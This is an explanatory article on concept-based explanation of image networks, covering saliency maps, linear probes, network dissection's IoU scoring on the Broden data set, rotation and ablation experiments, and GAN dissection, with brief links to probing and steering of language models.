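# Concept-based explanation of neural networks, from network dissection to concept activation vectors, and its relation to probing and steering in alignment research

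## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned, or why it gave a certain answer, in terms of properties that people can name, such as stripes, wheels, lamps or bone spurs. Networks calculate with pixel values and thousands of unlabeled internal numbers, so researchers have to find where, if anywhere, a named property shows up in those numbers. Two methods set the pattern for image networks. Network dissection, published in 2017, matches concepts to single internal components. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which matches concepts to weighted combinations of many components. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, later built similar tools for language models,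 inheriting some of these ideas and reinventing others.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has fixed. In practice, people fix the meaning by giving examples, such as a set of striped images or images with every lamp outlined.

### Inside an image network

An image classifier is a network that sorts photographs into classes, such as "zebra". It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear rule to every sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class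 usually has the highest logit, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute.

A unit is one hidden variable in such a layer. In an image network, a unit is a channel, which applies the same small pattern-matcher at every position in the picture. This produces a map of values, called the unit's activations, which are high where the pattern occurs. If a layer has m activations in total, they are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. For example, a late layer with 256 channels, each a 6-by-6 map, has 9,216 activations, so each photograph becomes a point in a 9,216-dimensional space.

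A direction in that space specifies a change to many activations at once, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. The dot product, which multiplies each activation by the direction's entry for it and adds up the products, measures how far along the direction a photograph lies. A single unit, taken at one position of its map, corresponds to a direction with only one nonzero entry.

A linear classifier takes the activations a, computes the weighted sum w·a + b, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive and "no" otherwise. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary, and the weights w form a direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the "yes" side. Training a linear classifier to tell striped pictures from other pictures by their activations therefore also produces a "stripes" direction.

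The gradient lists how fast an output changes when each number feeding into it rises a little. Saliency maps use the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels, while TCAV uses its gradient with respect to the activations of a middle layer.

### What saliency maps leave out

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a class score. The standard method comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). If the zebra score S were a weighted sum of the pixels of an image I, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. Real networks are far from linear, but close to any given photograph I₀ a linear formula approximates the score: S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀. One backward pass through the network computes w. Each pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of w across its three colour channels.

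Saliency maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. They got 46.4% of images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never been trained on object positions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) recounts that for years afterwards, "explaining" a network mostly meant producing maps of this kind.

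Kim and colleagues had two complaints about pixel maps. The first is that each map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how the network treats zebras in general must look through many maps and form an impression. In their example, the maps for two cat photographs highlight the ears to different degrees, which leaves it unclear how important ears are to "cat". The second is that users cannot choose what a map is about. If a map highlights a zebra's flank, the same pixels contain stripes, strong black-and-white contrast and the outline of a horse, and the user cannot choose among them. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a work on auditing concept methods, still motivates these methods with a version of the second complaint, that pixel maps fail to show what semantic evidence a model used.

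Researchers also worried that the maps might not reflect the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased a network's learned weights layer by layer, starting from the top. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, failed the test because its maps looked much the same before and after. The plain gradient passed, which matters here because TCAV is built on gradients. (Been Kim is an author of both the TCAV paper and *Sanity Checks*.) But the result for Guided Backpropagation depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed as well. The two criticisms from Kim and colleagues are stronger, since they would apply even to a perfectly faithful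 saliency map.

A concept-based explanation is a statement about a whole class in words the user chose, such as that stripes raise the zebra score and grass makes no difference. Concepts can also be built into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to predict named concepts such as "bone spur" from a knee X-ray, then grade the arthritis from those predictions alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a concept and see the grade change. This method requires concept labels for the training data, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

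### What existed before 2017

Network dissection and TCAV both start from a finished network, and neither started from nothing.

Network dissection grew out of the surprising finding that a network trained to recognise scenes had also learned to detect objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained the network on 2.4 million pictures in 205 categories, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", with no labels for objects. They then asked crowd workers to look at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, name the common theme and strike out the pictures that did not fit. In about 60% of units, the theme fitted more than three quarters of the pictures. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The network had apparently learned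 to detect objects because they help to tell scenes apart. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for naming the scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

Still, 115 of those 256 units detected no object. People also labelled each unit by looking only at the pictures that activated it most strongly, so the labels are little evidence of how the unit responds to other pictures.

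Concept-based explanation also draws on linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations and predicts some property of the input, without influencing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw input got the class wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily from layer to layer, to 31% near the end. The error fell because the information became easier for a simple classifier to use. The later layers had no additional information about the input, since each layer only processes the output of the one before it. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the file. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but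 a person facing the lion could not use it.

Alain and Bengio probed for the network's own classes, but they pointed out that a probe could be trained on any label, such as "stripes". Language researchers eagerly adopted the method. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations, and calls it one of the prominent ways to analyse language networks. In Alain and Bengio's 2016 experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. Random layers can make a property easier to read, so a good probe score is weak evidence that the network *learned* the property.

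The third ingredient was the discovery that directions can have meanings. Word vectors are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the words that appear near them in text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each kind of relation between words has a characteristic offset, or difference between the two words' vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the famous example that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" produces a vector whose nearest word is "Queen".

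Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such an offset to edit word vectors. Single pairs are noisy ("man" is also a verb), so they took the differences for ten pairs, such as she/he and mother/father, and extracted the direction g that accounts for most of the variation among them. To remove gender from a word that ought to be neutral, they replaced its vector w with w − (w·g)g and rescaled the result to length one. Some years later, language-model researchers applied the same method to activations, finding a direction from contrasting examples and projecting it out.

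Image generators, which turn a list of numbers into a picture, have meaningful directions too. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) did the King-and-Queen arithmetic with faces and found that it was unstable with single examples but worked when they averaged three per concept. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) cited word vectors as their inspiration and used a large set of labelled face photographs. They averaged the vectors of all faces with eyeglasses, subtracted the average of all faces without, and added the difference to a new face to give it glasses.

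This difference of means can also serve as a detector. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, built a "smile vector" this way and took its dot product with new faces to decide who was smiling. Over 40 attributes, such detectors were right 86% of the time, against 87% for the best purpose-built classifier in the comparison, though accuracy overstates how well any method does on rare attributes like baldness. Using the vector to remove a smile also made a face more masculine. About 53% of the women in the data smiled and only about 40% of the men, going by the counts in White's table, so the vector captured sex as well as smiling. White fixed this by repeating some training examples until the two were no longer correlated, but that works only for correlations that someone has noticed and has labels for.

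Kim and colleagues cite the work on probes and word vectors and present TCAV as an extension of it. They added a measure of how much a class score changes along such a direction.

### Present, used, changeable

Suppose a probe on the middle layers of the zebra network can tell striped pictures from plain ones. This shows that information about stripes is *present* in the activations. It doesn't show that the network *uses* that information, because the zebra score might depend on the animal's outline instead. Whether an engineer can *change* the answer by pushing the activations along the stripes direction is a third question. People easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of the next.

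Radford and colleagues tested early on whether a network uses a concept, not just whether the concept is present in its activations. They marked windows by hand in some of the bedroom images their generator produced, trained a linear classifier to tell which activations fell on a window, and switched off all 200 channels to which the classifier gave positive weight. The new bedrooms mostly had no windows, with other objects in their place. This is decent evidence that the generator used those channels to draw windows, though switching off so many at once is a blunt test.

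A network can encode a property without using it for a particular prediction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network for particle-detector data and found properties that could be read reliably from its activations, but removing them did not change the network's prediction of the particle's direction.

Changing a model's output by pushing its activations along a probe's direction is also poor evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), on video generators, argues that a direction is causal if the push reliably changes the motion in the video. This is true in the sense that later layers respond to the push, but *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) shows how little that may imply about use. A probe could read above-versus-below from the activations of a vision-language model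 with 94% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 59% of the time, about chance. Strengthening the vertical direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%, but the same intervention still gained 19.1 points when the picture was replaced with a blank grey one. The increase to 79% is therefore weak evidence that the intervention helped the model use information it had about the picture.

Steering can also work where reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of language model and task to see whether a direction could steer the model and whether the answer could be read from its intermediate layers. Steering worked and reading failed in 10 combinations, and the reverse happened in 3. The paper read the layers with the logit lens, which passes intermediate activations straight through the model's own output step. A trained probe might have found more,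 so the 10 cases do not prove that the information was absent.

Network dissection, in its 2017 form, takes on only the question of presence, and asks it of one unit at a time.

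## How does network dissection decide what a unit detects?

Network dissection treats a unit as a crude tool for outlining things in pictures and labels it with the concept it outlines best. For example, a unit gets the label "lamp" if the places where it fires strongly overlap lamps better than any other concept on a long list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) designed the method in *Network Dissection* to do the job of the crowd workers who had named the units of a scene network in 2014. In an extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out that naming units by hand was feasible for a layer of 256 but does not scale to much larger networks.

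Researchers run images through a trained network, record where each unit fires, and compare those places with labelled outlines of known concepts. The method needs no further training and no gradients.

### The Broden data set

The outlines come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts, Pascal-Context more objects, Pascal-Part more parts, OpenSurfaces materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset textures. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Broden has 63,305 pictures, according to conference slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, and 1,197 concepts in six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category.)

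Each concept corresponds to an English word. The researchers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car") and kept only concepts with at least ten pictures. One pixel can have several labels, so if a collection marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden lists it under "cat", "leg" and "black".

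The concepts are covered very unevenly, with a colour appearing in 59,250 pictures on average and a scene in only 38. Scenes and textures also have no outlines, because the original collections labelled whole pictures. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) could use only 682 concepts in *Net2Vec*, which required pixel-level outlines. For a scene, the entire picture counts as the outline, so a unit that recognises bedrooms by their headboards will overlap only a small part of each bedroom picture.

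### From activations to a score

The first step is to decide when a unit k counts as firing. Bau and colleagues collect its activations a_k at every position of every picture and set a threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. If a layer has 13-by-13 maps, the whole data set gives about 10.7 million positions, and the unit fires at about 53,000 of them, less than one per picture on average. Every unit gets its own threshold, so units with large activations and units with small ones fire equally often.

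A 13-by-13 map is much coarser than a photograph, so network dissection enlarges it to the size of the outlines. It places each original value at the centre of the patch of the picture it was computed from, then fills in the values between them by bilinear interpolation, which averages between neighbours. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k form a binary mask, M_k(x), which marks where the unit fires in picture x.

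The data set supplies a second mask, L_c(x), which marks the pixels that show concept c. The score is the intersection over union of the two masks, with the pixels added up over the data set:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Suppose a unit fires on 1,200 pixels of a picture, a lamp covers 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,200 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,900 pixels, so the IoU for this picture is 300/2,900, or about 0.10. If the unit also fires on 400 pixels of a second picture with no lamp, the score over both pictures falls to 300/3,300, or about 0.09. If a third picture has a lamp of 700 pixels and the unit doesn't fire, the score over all three falls to 300/4,000, or 0.075. False alarms and misses both lower a label's score, and large lamps affect it more than small ones.

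The sums for "lamp" include only pictures with at least one labelled object. Otherwise a unit's score would fall when it fired on a lamp in a texture photograph, where nobody had outlined any objects.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Many units exceed this threshold for several concepts, in which case only the concept with the highest IoU counts. They summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that at least one unit detects. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. In a version trained on 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units in conv5 were object detectors, but they covered only 40 different objects.

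### How strict is a cut-off of 0.04?

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is permissive. If two regions of equal size share a fraction f of their area, their IoU is f/(2 − f), which passes 0.04 once f is above about 0.077. A unit can therefore count as a lamp detector even if 92% of the pixels it fires on show no lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks the same. This supports the rankings much more than it supports any single unit's label.

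Still, a unit is unlikely to reach an IoU of 0.04 for a given concept by chance. If lamps cover 1% of all pixels and a unit fires on a random 0.5%, the expected IoU is about 0.003. To reach 0.04, the unit would have to fire on lamp pixels more than 11 times as often as expected by chance.

A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied an updated version of the method to VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. One unit matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, but its peak activation was enough to tell airliners and warplanes from other objects in an unrelated set of photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The mask covers only the unit's strongest responses, so it can easily miss most of an aeroplane that the unit has detected.

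The 0.5% threshold also makes some labels almost impossible to assign. Eleven colours share all the pixels in Broden, so the average colour covers about 9% of them, while a unit's mask covers about 0.5%. Even if every pixel in the mask were of that colour, the IoU would be at most about 0.055 (0.5/9). For a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, the IoU cannot reach the 0.04 cutoff.

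Zhou and colleagues tested other thresholds in the extended paper. With looser ones, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At the 0.5% threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but "brown" became the best label for both when the threshold was loose enough. They defend the tight threshold because it shows what is specific to each unit. That is reasonable, but it means that "horse" describes the unit's strongest responses and leaves out its weaker response to brown things.

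### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used an AlexNet trained on scenes and compared the method's labels with phrases that people had written for the same units in the 2014 study. Raters first checked the human-written phrases, and the comparison included only units whose phrase passed. For each unit, raters then saw a phrase and the 15 image patches that activated the unit most strongly, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or the method had produced the phrase.

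| Layer | Units people could name | Human labels accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the method's labels were descriptive 71% of the time and the human labels 91%. The human labels had an advantage because they had already passed one round of rating. But the 71% applies only to the 194 units that people could name, not to the whole layer.

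The extended paper breaks the conv5 result down by category. For objects, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels and 90% of the human labels. The gap was much larger for textures, at 39% against 96%. The method did slightly better than people on scenes (86% against 81%), though only 21 units were involved.

This check has the same weakness as the 2014 labels, since raters see only top-activating pictures. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate it with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a unit fires only on the dogs and the cat, someone who sees just those three pictures will find the label "animal" as good as "pet". But "pet" has an IoU of 1 and "animal" has an IoU of 0.5, because the unit doesn't fire on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which are also animals.

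Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring labels on real units. When they spoiled correct labels by randomly doubling the number of inputs marked as having the concept, scores based on top-activating inputs alone never fell. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, and for 93.6% when they instead deleted half the marks. Only five of the 18 measures, including IoU, passed both tests. IoU is therefore stricter in this respect than the human check that was supposed to validate it.

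On units whose true concept the researchers knew, ordinary correlation between activations and labels was better than IoU at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that IoU does worse because it treats every activation as either on or off, and no single threshold suits all units.

### Concepts the data set lacks

Network dissection can't find a concept that is missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. Even if it does so consistently, it will score poorly on every available label and look uninterpretable. The same can happen to a unit that detects something narrower than the available labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool, because it overlaps only a small fraction of the pixels marked "chair". A low count of detectors may therefore reflect the list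 of concepts more than the network. Bau and colleagues give this as the reason for the poor result at conv1, where Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of units well.

A gap in the vocabulary can also lead to a misleading label. People described one conv4 unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". The method labelled another unit "chequered", though people described it as detecting windows. A high score doesn't rule out a misleading label. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, a unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of 0.144, far above the cut-off, but it also fired on white ellipsoids. A "dog" unit with an IoU of 0.152 also fired on horses.

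The 2020 update enlarged the list to 1,825 concepts. Bau and colleagues replaced hand-drawn outlines with those from a segmentation model, a network trained to outline things in pictures. They also counted a unit as active at its top 1% of positions and kept the cut-off at 0.04. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. With a segmentation model, adding pictures takes much less work, but the model's mistakes now affect the scores, and somebody still has to write the list of concepts in advance. Later methods produce open-ended labels instead.

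### Which networks have more detectors?

Since every network is tested on the same 1,197 concepts, Bau and colleagues could compare networks by their number of unique detectors. They looked mostly at the last convolutional layer, because colours and textures dominate the early layers and most object detectors appear late. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and an untrained AlexNet had the fewest. The extended paper adds DenseNet, which ranks second.

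Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, although GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, ranks below VGG, with 16. Layer size is a more serious problem because a layer with more units has more chances to match different concepts. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their measure. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first instead.

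The training pictures mattered as well. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted by object, while the Places collections are sorted by scene. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors, which fits the 2014 finding that scene training produces object detectors. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the counts for objects:

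| Network | Training pictures | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

When trained on Places, ResNet has roughly ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they detect only about twice as many different objects, so most of the extra units are duplicates. The advantage of Places over ImageNet also depends on whether one counts all detectors or only different ones. ResNet had more detectors in total when trained on ImageNet, but a wider variety when trained on Places.

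Some of the networks learned without human labels, from tasks such as reassembling scrambled pictures, restoring colour or predicting a video frame's sound. These self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and none matched the same design trained on labelled pictures. Their detectors seem to depend on the training task. The network that learned to colour pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input was grey, while the one that learned from sound had detectors for cars and people's heads.

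Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained AlexNet on scenes. Starting from three other sets of random weights made little difference. Without dropout, which randomly silences units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations to speed up training, reduced the number of detectors considerably. Accuracy hardly changed (50.0% for the standard network, 49.2% without dropout and 50.5% with batch normalisation). They guess that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to mix units together during training. It doesn't always ruin interpretability, however, because ResNet uses it throughout and ranked first for interpretability.

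Widening AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 units to 768 produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Either AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or more concepts would not have helped it classify scenes.

The labels also change as a network learns. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, and one unit first detected roads and later cars. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. For most of the units that changed, the new concept had some visual resemblance to the old one, such as a similar shape or texture.

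A much larger human study casts doubt on the idea that newer networks have more readable units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people example pictures that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine networks. With ordinary photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two results are compatible. Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts from a list have their own unit in a layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict randomly sampled units, a test in which a wide layer has no advantage.

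### Rotating the units

All of these counts depend on the assumption that it makes sense to label single units, which may be wrong. If most directions in a layer's activation space correspond to some concept, single units will look meaningful only because any direction would. Bau and colleagues took this as the default view because other researchers had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. The alternative is that meaningful directions are rare and training tends to align them with single units.

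To decide between these views, they replaced the units with random mixtures and counted the detectors again. A case with two units shows how this works. Let a₁ be the activation of a lamp unit and a₂ that of a car unit, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

The new unit r₁ fires on both lamps and cars, so it matches each label less well than that label's original unit did. But no information is lost, because the original lamp unit equals (r₁ − r₂)/√2.

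Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a 256-dimensional rotation matrix Q uniformly at random and replaced the activations f(x) at each position with Qf(x). The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If the concepts were spread over all directions, the rotated layer would have matched about as many concepts, though different ones. Partial rotations also reduced the number of detectors, and larger rotations reduced it more. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and it reduced the number of detectors in both.

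The rotation does not make the network perform worse. If g stands for the later layers, the original network computes g(f(x)). Undoing the rotation before those layers gives g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)). Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations directly. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the later layers from scratch, reaching 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Interpretability, meaning how well single units match concepts, is therefore separate from how much information a layer holds and how well the network performs.

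Earlier researchers may have seen no difference between single units and random mixtures of units partly because they judged by the top-activating pictures. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top pictures are consistently heads, like those of a real head unit, but whose IoU over the whole data set is lower.

The experiment is good evidence that units are special compared with *random* directions, but this is a weak comparison in a space with 256 dimensions. A random direction gives each unit a typical weight of 1/16, so even a perfect lamp unit contributes little compared with the other 255 combined. Most units in conv5 are not object detectors, so the result doesn't justify expecting a concept in every unit. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues write that interpretable units are "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque. A good match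 between a unit and a concept also doesn't show that the network uses the unit.

Fong and Vedaldi used Broden's concepts to compare single units with directions chosen to fit a concept, a comparison that a random rotation does not provide. For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer. On average, the weighted combination outlined the concept better than the best single unit did, and for some colours it was up to four times as good.

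## Are single units the right place to look for a concept?

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit that matches a concept by ablating the unit, which means setting it to zero, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. In 2018, two groups ran such tests and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They gave each unit a class selectivity score:

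selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on zebras and 0.1 on all other classes scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then ablated units in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity hardly correlated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network,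 selective units were no more important than the rest.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on single units. Removing units reduced accuracy faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, than in networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks they trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

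This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed, as Morcos and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A perfect wheel detector would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity could be modest.

### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

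The two conclusions differ mainly because of averaging. When every class has equally many test pictures, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops, so a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A selective unit helps few classes by definition, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of its importance. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class that depended on it most.

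Averaging is a weaker explanation for the digit and CIFAR-10 results, because those tasks have only ten classes, so a 20-point drop on one class would lower the average by 2 points. Another possible reason is redundancy. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little harm even though the network uses it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this may explain some of the conflicting results, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units represented some of the same features.

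The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer as a baseline. This hurt single classes less than ablating units did. To test whether a unit's labels predict its role, they trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict, from a unit's IoU with each concept, which class would suffer most without that unit. On two other networks, it picked the correct class from the 365 options 38.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a unit's labels carry some information about how the network uses it.

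Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in their 2020 study of VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on training pictures. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

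| Units kept in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced average accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, close to guessing. When the network kept only those 20 units, accuracy fell just 3.6 points from the full network's level.

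Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much removing them hurt accuracy, not by their labels, so the experiment is stronger evidence that each class depends on a few units than that the labels explain why. Two other results support the labels. Units that ranked among the top four for many classes matched concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. And when the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree units responded less, and the bed, head and sofa units responded more.

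*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. Even careful ablation therefore can't show whether the network could have learned the task equally well without such a unit. For this reason, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a loss term that rewards or penalises class selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances of the input. It also reports that selectivity matters for learning early in training. Whether selective units are good for a network seems to depend on the stage of training and on what one wants from the network.

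### Removing trees and adding doors

An image generator allows a more direct test of a label, since removing the "tree" units should remove trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from photographs. It used a segmentation model to outline the objects in the generated pictures, then labelled units by IoU much as before.

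They then intervened on a set of units in two ways. They set the units to zero to get an ablated picture, x_a, and to a fixed high value to get a picture with the units inserted, x_i. The causal effect of the units on a concept c is the difference in how much of c appears:

effect = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c marks the pixels that show c, and E averages over pictures and positions. There are too many sets of 20 units among 512 to try them all, so the researchers gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to make the effect as large as possible, and kept the units with the highest weights. These units removed more trees than the units with the highest IoU for trees did, so the units that best match a concept don't always have the most effect on it.

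In a GAN that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows in generated bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has learned which objects are optional, since conference rooms always have chairs and building codes require bedroom windows. A simpler explanation is that some objects depend on more than 20 units. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas, and in 2015 Radford and colleagues switched off 200 channels to remove most windows from generated bedrooms.

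The 2020 study used the labels to choose which units to remove. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees from a generator of church scenes eliminated 53.3% of the tree pixels and revealed the walls and windows behind the trees. This is direct evidence that the generator uses the labelled units to draw trees, though almost half of the tree pixels remained.

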